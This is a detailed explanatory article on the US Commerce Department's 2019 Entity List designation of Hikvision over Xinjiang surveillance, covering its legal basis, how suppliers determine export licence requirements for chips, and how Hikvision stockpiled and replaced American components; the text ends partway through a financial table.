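# Hikvision's 2019 addition to the US Commerce Department Entity List

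## Why and how the US government listed Hikvision

Hikvision is a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive goods covered by US export rules only if the supplier has a licence. Officials said that Hikvision and 27 other Chinese organisations added in the same rule had played a part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest. Anyone selling Hikvision chips or software covered by those rules now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Americans could still import the company's cameras.

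### Hikvision and its Xinjiang contracts

Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology was founded in 2001 and is based in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou. It sells cameras, recorders and software for managing footage, and has smaller businesses in smart-home devices and robots. According to Hikvision's *2019 Annual Report* (2020), it took in 57.66 billion yuan that year (a little over $8 billion), nearly 16% more than the year before, and operated in more than 150 countries and regions. Its "actual controller", a term used in Chinese company filings, was China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned group that develops military electronics. CETC held 38.88% of the shares through a subsidiary and another 1.93% through its 52nd Research Institute. The directors stated in the same report that Hikvision ran its business and finances independently of its shareholders, though Hikvision's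 chairman, Chen Zongnian, was also the legal representative of the CETC subsidiary with the controlling stake.

The New York Times reported in May 2019, in an article archived by News Sniffer, that Chinese authorities had detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in indoctrination camps in Xinjiang. The police also watched people outside the camps. A US State Department passage quoted in Kharon's *Chinese Firms Use U.S. Tech in Xinjiang Surveillance* describes a database that tracked residents' movements, phone app use, and even electricity and petrol consumption. China's foreign ministry calls all this lawful counterterrorism, and the region had a history of stabbings and bombings. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the surveillance was "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory", as quoted in IPVM's *Hikvision Pelco cameras pictured in CBS feature on Xinjiang*.

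Reporters had documented Hikvision's part in this system more than a year before the listing. In *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state*, an investigation for the news agency AFP, Dooley (2018) reported that Hikvision had won at least five security contracts in the region in 2017, worth a total of 1.85 billion yuan according to Its114, a trade website with government ties. AFP also obtained the tender for one of the five, a 309 million yuan project in Moyu, a poor rural county of 530,000 people. The county wanted about 35,000 cameras to watch its streets, schools, offices and 967 mosques, where they would be used to check that imams kept to a "unified" government script. It also wanted six video monitoring systems for its "re-education centres". AFP found that the authorities had sent a fifth of the adults in one Moyu village to such centres.

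Moyu financed the project through a public-private partnership, in which the contractor puts up much of the money and earns it back over years of operation. It offered Hikvision an annual return of 8%, which it hoped to pay partly out of traffic fines from the new cameras. A Hikvision representative told AFP that the project was "continuing" and declined to say more because it was "secret".

A month later the Financial Times and IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry, described the mosque cameras in more detail. They found that Hikvision was to supply face-recognition cameras for mosque entrances across the county as part of a $46 million project, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision providing nearly one thousand facial recognition cameras for surveillance system*.

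In 2022, IPVM's Conor Healy published the fullest account of all five contracts in *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, using contract documents and Hikvision's financial filings.

| Place | Value (US$ million) | What Hikvision agreed to provide | To operate until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pishan County | 53 | Face recognition across the county; surveillance of mosques and a detention camp | 2040 |
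| Moyu County | 46 | About 35,000 cameras; face recognition at 967 mosques; surveillance of a detention camp | 2035 |
| Yutian County | 58 | "Safe city" policing system; surveillance of mosques and a detention camp | 2034 |
| Urumqi, high-tech zone | 73 | About 30,000 cameras; data centres; police checkpoints; drones | 2028 |
| Luopu (Lop) County | 55 | County surveillance system; video analysis centre | no date given |

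Healy puts the total at about 1.86 billion yuan, which almost exactly matches the figure AFP had published four years earlier. His dollar figures are rounder, with a total of about $275 million, while the five separate values add up to $285 million. The total was small for Hikvision, equal to about 4% of its revenue for 2017 alone, and the work stretched over many years.

Contracts prove what the police ordered and what Hikvision agreed to do, but they are weaker evidence of how the cameras were used. The most direct testimony about their use comes from Ovalbek Turdakun, a former detainee whose account appears in The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Turdakun said that guards watched his cell around the clock for ten months and used Hikvision cameras and loudspeakers to order the men inside to sit still and keep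 quiet. His account became public only after the listing, as did a tender that IPVM found for a project in the Aksu area. In the tender, officials wrote that most of Xinjiang's county and city "stability maintenance" command centres used Hikvision's platform. Hikvision disputes any involvement in abuses. In December 2024 it disclosed that it was leaving its Xinjiang contracts, which Turkistan Times' *China's Dahua Technology Ends Xinjiang Projects* mentions in its report on a similar exit by Dahua, Hikvision's main rival.

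### The decision of October 2019

The US government created the Entity List in 1997 to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction and gradually made it a general security tool, according to Carter and Crumpler's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in the month of Hikvision's listing. The government had already added the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei over breaches of US sanctions on Iran. In May 2019 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar blacklisting for Hikvision.

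The Commerce Department listed Hikvision under the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on exporting commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. Under section 744.11(b) of the EAR, officials can list an organisation if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. They can also list those who act on its behalf. Officials therefore need well-founded suspicion, which is considerably less than proof in court, and they can act on a risk before any harm has occurred.

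The End-User Review Committee applies the test for listing. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the October 2019 outcome in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), but did not publish a vote tally.

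Hikvision had no formal opportunity to respond before it was listed. US agencies must ordinarily publish a proposed rule, take public comments and wait before the final version takes effect, but section 1762 of the 2018 act exempts export control rules from these requirements. BIS announced the listing on Monday 7 October 2019, and it took effect that Wednesday, except for goods already in transit. On Tuesday, Hikvision said it was still assessing the potential impact, Reuters reported. The State Department announced visa restrictions the same day on Chinese officials it held responsible for abuses in Xinjiang. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) describes this companion measure.

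Twenty of the 28 new entries are police bodies: the Public Security Bureau of the Xinjiang regional government, 18 bureaus beneath it, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight are companies:

- Hikvision and Dahua Technology, which make surveillance cameras
- SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which develop face recognition
- iFlytek, which develops speech recognition
- Xiamen Meiya Pico, a digital forensics company
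- Yixin Science and Technology, also known as Ecguard

BIS said the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies were "enabling" them. The distinction had no practical effect, since all 28 received the same licence terms. The word "enabling" does not appear in the test, which covers those "involved" in harmful activities and those acting for them. BIS evidently regarded equipping an abusive police force as a form of involvement, which seems a fair reading, though officials did not say so explicitly. The word was arguably mild for Hikvision, which did more than sell cameras to the police. It had agreed to help finance the systems, build them and then run them, in Pishan's case until 2040.

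The stated ground was also narrower than the case American politicians usually made against the company. BIS relied only on foreign policy interests. It did not allege that Hikvision's cameras endangered American networks, and it did not mention CETC. It said that reviewing exports in advance would help it keep American items from being put to such uses.

Some observers suspected that the listing had another purpose, to weaken Chinese industry, because it came during a trade dispute and hit several companies that Beijing had named as national champions in artificial intelligence. Carter and Crumpler concluded that the decision was "about Xinjiang first and foremost", although it also fitted the administration's wider aims in AI. The list supports their conclusion because it included the police in Kashgar, who did not need to be listed to weaken Chinese industry. Newspapers had also been reporting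 on the Xinjiang contracts since 2018. Still, both motives could have influenced the committee, and the published reasons are not detailed enough to show how much weight each department gave to either.

### The legal basis

BIS made its accusation in a single sentence of the rule, writing that the 28 entities "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It gave no finding about Hikvision in particular and cited no contract, camp or date involving the company. The committee stated that it had made the required determination for each of the 28, so it must have had some "specific and articulable facts" about Hikvision, but it did not publish them.

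The 2017 contracts are the most likely basis for the listing. They were public, named Hikvision, and tied it to police forces listed in the same rule. Pishan, Moyu, Yutian and Luopu are all in Hotan Prefecture, whose Public Security Bureau is one of the twenty police entries, and the Urumqi bureau is another. Hikvision's entry gives two addresses in Hangzhou and one in Urumqi, on the 23rd floor of Yingke Plaza. The contracts' role is an inference, but they would probably have been enough to meet the reasonable-cause standard.

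A harder objection was that human rights abuses were not a valid ground for a listing. Section 744.11(b) set out five kinds of activity that could justify one, and in 2019 none of them concerned human rights. BIS could reply that these were only illustrative under the regulation, but an objection based on the statute was more difficult to answer. Changji Esquel, a textile company, raised that objection in court after the Commerce Department listed it in July 2020 over alleged forced labour at its Xinjiang spinning mill. Global Labor Justice's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker* describes the case as the first challenge to the use of the Entity List for human rights. It reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where Judge Katsas wrote the opinion in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022).

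The company based its argument on the 2018 act, which tells the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of foreign persons found to be a threat to the United States. The act ties that list to the aims in a single subsection, 4811(2)(A), which covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in subsection (D). The company argued that Congress, by naming some purposes for the list, had excluded the others, including protecting human rights. The argument applied equally to Hikvision, because the October 2019 rule was, as Katsas noted, the first in which the department had listed anyone for human rights abuses.

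The government answered in a February 2022 brief that Congress had "nowhere prohibited" listing organisations that posed some other kind of threat, according to MLex's *Changji Esquel Textile not entitled to injunction over US Entity List designation* (2022). The court agreed in July 2022. It relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the act, so long as no law forbids it. Since subsection (D) makes protecting human rights one of the purposes of export controls, listing abusers helps to carry out the act. The judges added that the company's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that the Secretary could probably set up a separate list of human rights abusers, which made it difficult to argue that the law forbade putting the same names on the existing list.

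The court ruled for the government on narrow grounds. Congress had barred ordinary judicial review of export control decisions, so Changji Esquel could win only by showing that the department had broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. The court found none, so it decided that the company was unlikely to succeed and should not get a preliminary injunction. It did not have to decide whether the government's reading of the act was the best one. It also declined to examine whether the department had enough facts about the company, because that would amount to the review Congress had ruled out. This second limit matters most for Hikvision. BIS had at least accused Changji Esquel of something specific, forced labour, and the court still would not examine the basis for the accusation. A court would likewise refuse to consider a complaint that the 2019 rule contains no findings on Hikvision.

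### The March 2023 rule and the Hikvision subsidiaries

Eight months later, BIS amended section 744.11(b) of its regulations to state expressly that US foreign policy interests include "the protection of human rights throughout the world". The amendment, published in the Federal Register as *Additions to the Entity List* (2023), took effect on 28 March 2023. Officials said it only confirmed a longstanding position, and they cited the Esquel ruling and Entity List rules from 2012 and 2014.

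Those two rules support BIS's position less than it claimed. The passage BIS quoted from them refers to "export control violations involving abuse of human rights", but in 2019 BIS had not accused Hikvision of violating export controls. *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*, Wang's South China Morning Post report on the amendment, called human rights a new criterion. It was new to the regulation's wording, but BIS had been listing companies on this ground for more than three years. Only Congress can rewrite the statute, so the amendment could not settle the argument over it.

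In the same action BIS listed eleven more organisations, from Burma, China, Nicaragua and Russia. The five Chinese ones were all Hikvision subsidiaries:

- Luopu Haishi Dingxin Electronic Technology
- Moyu Haishi Electronic Technology
- Pishan Haishi Yong'an Electronic Technology
- Urumqi Haishi Xin'an Electronic Technology
- Yutian Haishi Meitian Electronic Technology

BIS did not mention the companies' parent. Wang traced them to Hikvision through Qichacha, a Chinese company database, which also showed that investment vehicles tied to local governments owned part of each company. Each company's name matches the location of a different one of the five 2017 contracts. The Urumqi company's registered office is in Yingke Plaza, the same building as the Hikvision office that BIS listed in 2019.

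The five subsidiaries needed their own entries because a listing did not automatically apply to a company's legally separate subsidiaries, as Hogan Lovells had warned clients in 2019. The Hikvision companies closest to the Xinjiang projects had therefore been formally outside the restrictions on their parent for almost three and a half years. When BIS listed them, it said they were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy, whereas in 2019 it had said Hikvision was "enabling" such activities.

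## How a supplier tells whether a chip may be sold to Hikvision

Before selling a chip to Hikvision, a supplier has to work out whether a listed company is taking part in the deal, whether the chip is subject to the EAR, and how BIS would treat a licence application. The second question is usually the hardest to settle. One chip from a US company can be subject to the EAR while another from the same company is not, because the first was made in Arizona and the second in Taiwan.

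### Who takes part in the deal

Under the October 2019 rule, a supplier needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when Hikvision is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. A consignee receives the goods, and an intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, receives them on their way to someone else. BIS confirms in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) that a supplier needs a licence even if a listed company is only forwarding the goods or buying them on another company's behalf.

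The supplier therefore has to check every name in the deal against the list. BIS made this a little easier in June 2020, when it replaced the name "Hikvision" with "Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co., Ltd." and kept "Hikvision" as an alias (BIS, 2020). The restrictions apply to the company at any address, even one missing from its entry. If a buyer shares an address with a listed company or has nearly the same name, BIS treats that as a "red flag", a warning sign that the supplier has to investigate.

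The listing covers Hikvision's branch offices because they are legally part of the company. It does not cover separate subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists them by name. BIS listed one subsidiary, Hangzhou Hikmicro Sensing Technology, in December 2021, along with CETC's 52nd Research Institute, and listed five more subsidiaries in 2023.

Selling to an unlisted subsidiary still carries some risk. BIS advises suppliers to make sure the subsidiary really is a separate company and that the goods will not end up with its listed parent. A subsidiary that acts as a front for Hikvision is probably breaking the law. A factory subsidiary that buys chips for cameras its parent will sell seems harder to judge. A supplier in doubt can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

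BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Control alone does not trigger the rule, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, so it would not cover a company that Hikvision controlled with a 45% stake if no other listed company owned a share.

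The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, Hikvision's unlisted subsidiaries can buy goods that Hikvision cannot. BIS's online copy of the regulations still carried some of the suspended wording in August 2026, so suppliers need to read it carefully.

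### Whether the chip is subject to the EAR

BIS sets out the reach of its rules in Part 734 of the EAR, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An item is subject to the EAR if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It is in the United States, even if it is only passing through on its way to another country.
- It is of US origin, wherever in the world it is now.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled US parts or software.
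- It is foreign-made but falls under a foreign direct product rule because of the US technology, software or equipment behind it.

Whether US export rules cover a chip does not depend on the seller's nationality or the chip's brand. BIS also regulates some activities of Americans directly, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, but an ordinary sale of camera chips would not normally be among them.

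The condition about US parts is the de minimis rule. Under this rule, most foreign-made goods going to China are subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of their value. The manufacturer calculates this share by dividing the total value of the controlled US content by the value of the finished product. Both values are normally fair market prices, and the manufacturer has to keep a record of its method. A few kinds of US content have no minimum. For example, a single US part from certain military or satellite categories brings a foreign product under the EAR if the product is going to China.

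A supplier needs a licence to send Hikvision any item subject to the EAR. Whether a product is subject to the EAR can depend on which of its US parts count as "controlled". In its *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, BIS tells manufacturers to count only the parts that would need a licence for the product's country of destination. It adds that Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List, "should not be used" for this purpose. A US part that could go to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a licence therefore does not count, even when the finished product is going to Hikvision. The law firm Covington gave clients the same reading the day after the listing took effect, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

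Foreign direct product rules depend on how a factory made the item, and the item need not contain any US parts. There are several of these rules, and each one applies only to certain products going to certain places or buyers. Three of them could matter to a company selling chips to Hikvision:

- **The national security rule** covers products that a manufacturer makes with certain sensitive US technology, if the products are themselves under national security controls and are going to China or other specified countries. An ordinary camera processor would not normally meet that description.
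- **The Entity List rules** include two that reach chips made with much less sensitive US technology or equipment. They apply only to deals involving listed companies whose entries carry particular footnotes.
- **The advanced computing rule** covers powerful AI chips and products containing them.

A footnote on Hikvision's entry could bring most foreign-made chips under the EAR, because most of the world's chip factories use some US equipment. The June 2020 version of the entry has no footnote, but BIS can add one at any time, so a supplier has to check the current entry before every sale.

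### Licence terms

The licence requirement covers even ordinary commercial products. Many of these fall into a residual category called EAR99, and suppliers can usually ship them to China without a licence, but they need one to ship them to Hikvision. Suppliers also cannot use licence exceptions, which normally let exporters make certain shipments without applying for a licence.

BIS reviews nearly all applications for Hikvision, including those for chips, under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. It reviews a few other items case by case, without that presumption. These are mainly equipment for detecting explosives, radiation and chemical or biological agents, with some related software and technology, and certain medical and protective products.

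In July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Bureau of Industry and Security added items needed to "detect, identify and treat infectious disease" to the exceptions eligible for case-by-case review. A company selling parts for fever-screening cameras could have asked for review on that ground. The exceptions do not help the maker of an ordinary camera processor.

### Three worked examples

Suppose a US manufacturer sells a processor made in the United States to a distributor in Singapore, which plans to resell it to Hikvision in Hangzhou. The chip remains a US-origin item wherever it goes, so the distributor needs a licence even though it is not American and the chip has already left the United States. It would still need one if the chip were already in a warehouse in Shenzhen, because the EAR also cover transfers within a country. The de minimis rule does not exempt the chip, because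 it applies only to foreign-made products. BIS would presumably refuse the licence application.

Suppose a US company's engineers in California design a camera processor, and a factory in Taiwan makes it and ships it directly to Hikvision in Hangzhou. The chip has never been in the United States and is not of US origin. Its American design does not count towards the 25% limit on controlled US content, because BIS excludes technology and source code "used to design or produce" foreign-made goods from the calculation. If the chip contains little or no controlled US content and no foreign direct product rule applies, the US company can sell it to Hikvision without a licence.

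The company would need a licence, however, if it shipped the same chip from a warehouse in Texas, if the chip were a powerful AI processor, or if BIS put one of the relevant footnotes on Hikvision's entry. The chip's brand doesn't determine whether a licence is needed. A European company that had its processors made in a US factory would need one to sell them to Hikvision, while an American competitor with a factory in Taiwan might not.

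Suppose a Taiwanese company assembles a server and sells it to Hikvision in China for $10,000 (all prices here are invented). The server contains $4,000 of US-made parts. These are $3,000 of ordinary processors and drives that could go to an unlisted Chinese buyer without a licence, and a $1,000 specialised component that needs a licence for China. Assume that no foreign direct product rule applies and that every part is in a category with a de minimis level.

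| How the company counts controlled US content | Controlled content | Share of the $10,000 price | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By destination country, as BIS instructs | $1,000 | 10% | No |
| By customer, which is the mistake | $4,000 | 40% | Yes |

The correct share is 10%, so the server is not subject to the EAR and the company can sell it to Hikvision. If the specialised component were worth $3,000, the share would be 30% and the whole server would need a licence.

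Hikvision cannot buy a US-made drive by itself without a licence, but it can receive the same drive inside a foreign server. This gap in the listing does not appear to be an oversight, since BIS expressly tells manufacturers to leave Part 744 out of the calculation. A replacement drive sent separately after the sale still needs a licence, because it is a US-origin item.

### Common mistakes

A supplier that sells through distributors needs a licence if Hikvision is the end user, even though Hikvision's name may never appear on an order, so it has to find out where its distributors send the goods. Middlemen can be listed too. In December 2022 BIS listed Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of memory chips, over concerns that it might divert goods to Huawei and Hikvision, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*.

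Suppliers can also overlook that a software update may need a licence even when the original product did not. The company that sold the $10,000 server would need a licence to send Hikvision a US-made update later. BIS applies the de minimis rule to some US software when it comes with a foreign product, but not when a supplier sends it separately. Software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction is generally outside the EAR, though special conditions apply to encryption.

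Technical help can also require a licence. An engineer who sends Hikvision unpublished design information, or explains it on a call, may be releasing technology that is subject to the EAR. Covington warned in 2019 that such releases to Hikvision's representatives would need a licence "wherever located", including at a meeting in California. By contrast, BIS does not prohibit selling goods to a Hikvision employee who is in the United States, but the seller may be breaking the law if it knows that the employee plans to take them abroad without a licence.

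The Entity List covers what suppliers send to Hikvision, and BIS has no authority over imports. People confuse the listing with separate US restrictions on Hikvision's own products. Congress has barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision surveillance equipment, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic devices for the US market, has restricted approvals of new Hikvision equipment.

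A Hikvision camera in an American shop is subject to the Export Administration Regulations because it is in the United States, even though it was made in China. If the shop sends a faulty camera back to Hikvision in Hangzhou for repair, it needs a licence because it is exporting to a listed company.

### Separate controls on advanced AI chips

For the most powerful chips, checking the Entity List is no longer enough. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send certain advanced computing chips to China, according to the National Law Review. The requirement applies to any Chinese buyer, including Hikvision subsidiaries that are not on the list. It also covers chips made in foreign factories, under the advanced computing rule, so the Taiwanese-made chip in the second example would need a licence if it were a powerful AI processor.

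Delivering the chips to an office outside China would not avoid the license requirements either. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* reports that BIS guidance confirms the requirements apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

A Chinese company can also use chips without receiving them, by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. BIS addressed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

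According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, and the de minimis rule does not apply.

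The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought its chips for other customers. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS made an exception for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, but Hikvision could not rely on it to train a face-recognition model.

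## How Hikvision kept and replaced its chip supply

Hikvision began preparing for a US ban about a year before it came, and built up a stock of parts. After the listing in October 2019, it kept buying from American companies where the rules allowed while it looked for other chips to design its products around. In 2020, new US rules aimed at Huawei cut off one of the main alternatives, Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon.

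### What Hikvision bought from American companies

Inside a surveillance camera, an image sensor turns light into an electrical signal, and a system-on-chip turns that signal into compressed video. A system-on-chip combines the camera's processor, video encoder and often its image-recognition circuits in a single chip. Recorders and servers store the footage on hard drives, and some servers have powerful processors that pick out faces or vehicles in footage from many cameras at once.

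American companies sold Hikvision parts for every stage. John Honovich, the founder of IPVM, named five of these suppliers in the South China Morning Post's *US adds Chinese surveillance giant Hikvision to trade blacklist*. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral on 20 October 2019 named two more, ON Semiconductor and Texas Instruments.

- Nvidia and Intel sold processors, including those used for image recognition.
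- Ambarella, based in California, sold systems-on-chip for cameras.
- ON Semiconductor makes image sensors and power chips, and Texas Instruments makes processors and analogue chips.
- Western Digital and Seagate sold hard drives.

Bloomberg reported that Hikvision had been moving to Chinese components for years but still relied on Intel, ON Semiconductor and Texas Instruments, particularly for higher-end chips.

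Some of these parts were much easier to replace than others. Many power and analogue chips have close equivalents from other manufacturers. Hard drives use standard connectors, so swapping brands takes little engineering, but the only other large maker is Toshiba of Japan.

Systems-on-chip are harder to replace because the camera's circuit board and software depend on them. Ambarella told investors in 2020 that for a manufacturer, changing suppliers "involves significant cost, time, effort and risk". Nvidia's processors were probably the hardest to replace, since developers often write image-recognition software with Nvidia's programming tools.

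Ambarella also depended on Hikvision. *Ambarella Drops as Analysts See Risks From Chinese Tech Blacklist* (Calderone, 2019) reports that Morgan Stanley analysts estimated Hikvision accounted for a high-teens percentage of Ambarella's revenue, and Dahua for a similar share. The analysts put ON Semiconductor's exposure to Hikvision in the low single digits. Ambarella therefore had a much stronger reason than ON Semiconductor to look for a lawful way to keep selling to Hikvision.

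### The 2019 stockpile

Hikvision nearly doubled its stock of parts in the first half of 2019. Its *2019 Interim Report* (2019) lists raw materials worth 2.99 billion yuan at the end of June, up from 1.55 billion six months earlier. Finished goods rose by a third to 4.73 billion yuan, and total inventory rose from 5.73 billion to 8.61 billion.

Huang Fanghong, the company's board secretary, told investors in July that there was no sanction yet but one might come suddenly. Dai reported in *Chinese surveillance giant Hikvision stockpiles crucial parts* that Huang said Hikvision had other suppliers available, but it needed time to switch and they needed time to organise production. The company decided to stockpile after seeing the US sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, according to TechNode. Ambarella noticed the extra orders and told investors in June that its two largest Chinese customers were accumulating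 inventory, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Lobbying Against And Preparing For Potential US Sanctions*.

How long the stock would have lasted is unclear. Hikvision's cost of sales averaged about 2.1 billion yuan a month in the first half of 2019, so 2.99 billion yuan of parts would cover about six weeks of production if they were a typical mix. But Hikvision had little reason to stockpile parts such as screws and casings. If it spent most of the extra 1.4 billion yuan on American chips, which make up only part of a camera's cost, those chips could have lasted much longer. Huawei had reportedly stored a year's worth of American parts before its own listing, according to IPVM.

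Hikvision could easily afford to stockpile parts as a precaution. It held 21.8 billion yuan in cash and bank balances at the end of June, about seven times the value of its raw materials. Its allowance for parts losing value rose from 4.7 million to 31.1 million yuan, but this was still only about 1% of the stock's value.

### What the American suppliers did

Ten days after the listing took effect, Huang told investors that most of Hikvision's American suppliers were still doing business with it, within the export rules and without special licences. This was plausible because the rules did not cover many foreign-made chips. TechCentral noted that Intel and Micron had already found ways to keep supplying Huawei. However, Huang was speaking about the suppliers as a group and had an interest in reassuring investors.

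Ambarella's *Form 8-K* (2019), a notice to investors dated 15 October, supports Huang's account. The company said that the listing would restrict sales of its US-made chips, but that it expected to keep shipping foreign-made ones, which brought in most of its revenue from the newly listed customers. The foreign-made chips included its recently introduced computer-vision chips, so the exemption was not limited to old or simple products.

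Samsung makes most of Ambarella's chips, at plants in Texas and South Korea. In 2020 most of them came from South Korea. Other companies assembled and tested the chips in Taiwan, and Ambarella shipped them from a warehouse in Hong Kong, so those made in South Korea could reach Hikvision without entering the United States.

Ambarella could not easily move its Texas production to South Korea to avoid the restrictions. In its report for the quarter ending April 2026, the company said each of its chips comes from only one plant and that moving production to a backup supplier would probably take at least two quarters.

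A year after the listing, Ambarella named Hikvision and Dahua in a filing and confirmed that it could still lawfully ship them some foreign-made chips. But its total revenue for the quarter to October 2020 fell 17% from a year earlier, to $56.1 million. The company attributed part of the fall to weaker demand from its two largest Chinese customers, who had built up stock the year before and were worried about trade tensions. Hikvision's stockpiling had probably moved some of Ambarella's 2020 sales into 2019. Weak European demand and a slowdown in the car industry also reduced revenue.

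Ambarella has since become less dependent on surveillance cameras. Its largest end customer in early 2026 was Insta360, a Chinese maker of action cameras. Ambarella still tells investors that it cannot sell certain products to several Chinese customers.

In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) drew on leaked emails, procurement records and more than 100 interviews for the Associated Press. He found that Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three biggest surveillance firms to add AI to camera systems across the country, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. The partnerships lasted until the US government imposed sanctions. The three firms must include Hikvision, the largest, and the sanctions on it were presumably the October 2019 listing.

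Kang also found from procurement records that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese police systems. These records cover what the police use and do not show that either company still sells to Hikvision.

In 2023, The China Project reported that Hikvision was still selling surveillance equipment that used Nvidia chips and could track Uyghurs. Hikvision could have obtained the chips without anyone breaking the rules, either by buying them before the listing or by receiving them inside foreign-made servers.

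Seagate kept marketing its products for surveillance in China. In 2022 it wrote on the Chinese app WeChat that it sold drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that police could use to "control key persons", Kang reported, and in 2025 it promoted its products to Chinese police. These promotions do not show that Seagate was still selling drives to Hikvision. Both Seagate and Western Digital told the Associated Press that they follow the law wherever they operate.

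### Replacement chips and the loss of HiSilicon

In October 2019 Hikvision was still deciding which products would keep their original parts and which would get what Huang called a "replacement design". The obvious source of replacement systems-on-chip was HiSilicon, then the leading supplier of chips for surveillance cameras.

HiSilicon designed its chips but relied on outside factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, to make them. In May 2020 BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with certain US software, technology or equipment. It widened the rule further in August. TSMC used American equipment, so it could no longer make HiSilicon's chips without a licence.

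Hikvision could use up any HiSilicon chips it already had but could not count on getting more, so it had to find other designs. The 2020 rules made chips from this Chinese supplier harder to get, yet Hikvision could still buy some of Ambarella's American-designed chips because a factory in South Korea made them.

Several smaller companies also sell systems-on-chip for surveillance cameras, including Fullhan in Shanghai, SigmaStar in Xiamen and Novatek in Taiwan. Fullhan already supplied Hikvision. Outsiders cannot easily track how Hikvision's orders moved among these companies. In its 2019 interim accounts, for example, Hikvision disclosed that its five largest prepayments totaled 387 million yuan but did not name the recipients.

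The same accounts list a stake worth 104 million yuan in Maxio Technology, a Hangzhou company that designs controller chips for solid-state drives. Hikvision also had its own storage business. The stake and the storage business gave it some Chinese technology for storing footage, although solid-state drives usually cost too much to replace hard drives in large video archives.

Software can also reduce the need for hardware. In a promotional article, 每经网's *海康威视第三季度 营收、扣非净利增速双双创新高* (2026), Hikvision says its newer video compression lets customers store more footage in the same space. It also advertises large AI models that can run on devices at the customer's site, so it must have found processors that can run them, though the article does not identify the chips.

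Hikvision could lose many of these substitutes in the same way if BIS added a footnote to its entry.

### Hikvision's finances since the listing

Hikvision's revenue kept growing after 2019, but its profit grew much more slowly. The table uses Hikvision's filings and announcements, GIT Sicherheit's *Hikvision reports Q3 2020 financial results* (2020), and two summaries from the financial data company Quartr, *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (002415) Q3 2024 earnings summary* and *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (002415) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. The 2023 figures and the 2024 profit are calculated from growth rates reported later.

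| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | Gross margin | R&D share of revenue | Inventory at end of period (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49.8 | 11.4 | – | 9.0% | 5.7 |
| January–June 2019 | 23.9 | 4.2 | 46.3% | – | 8.6 |
| 2019 | 57.7 | 12.4 | – | 9.5% | – |
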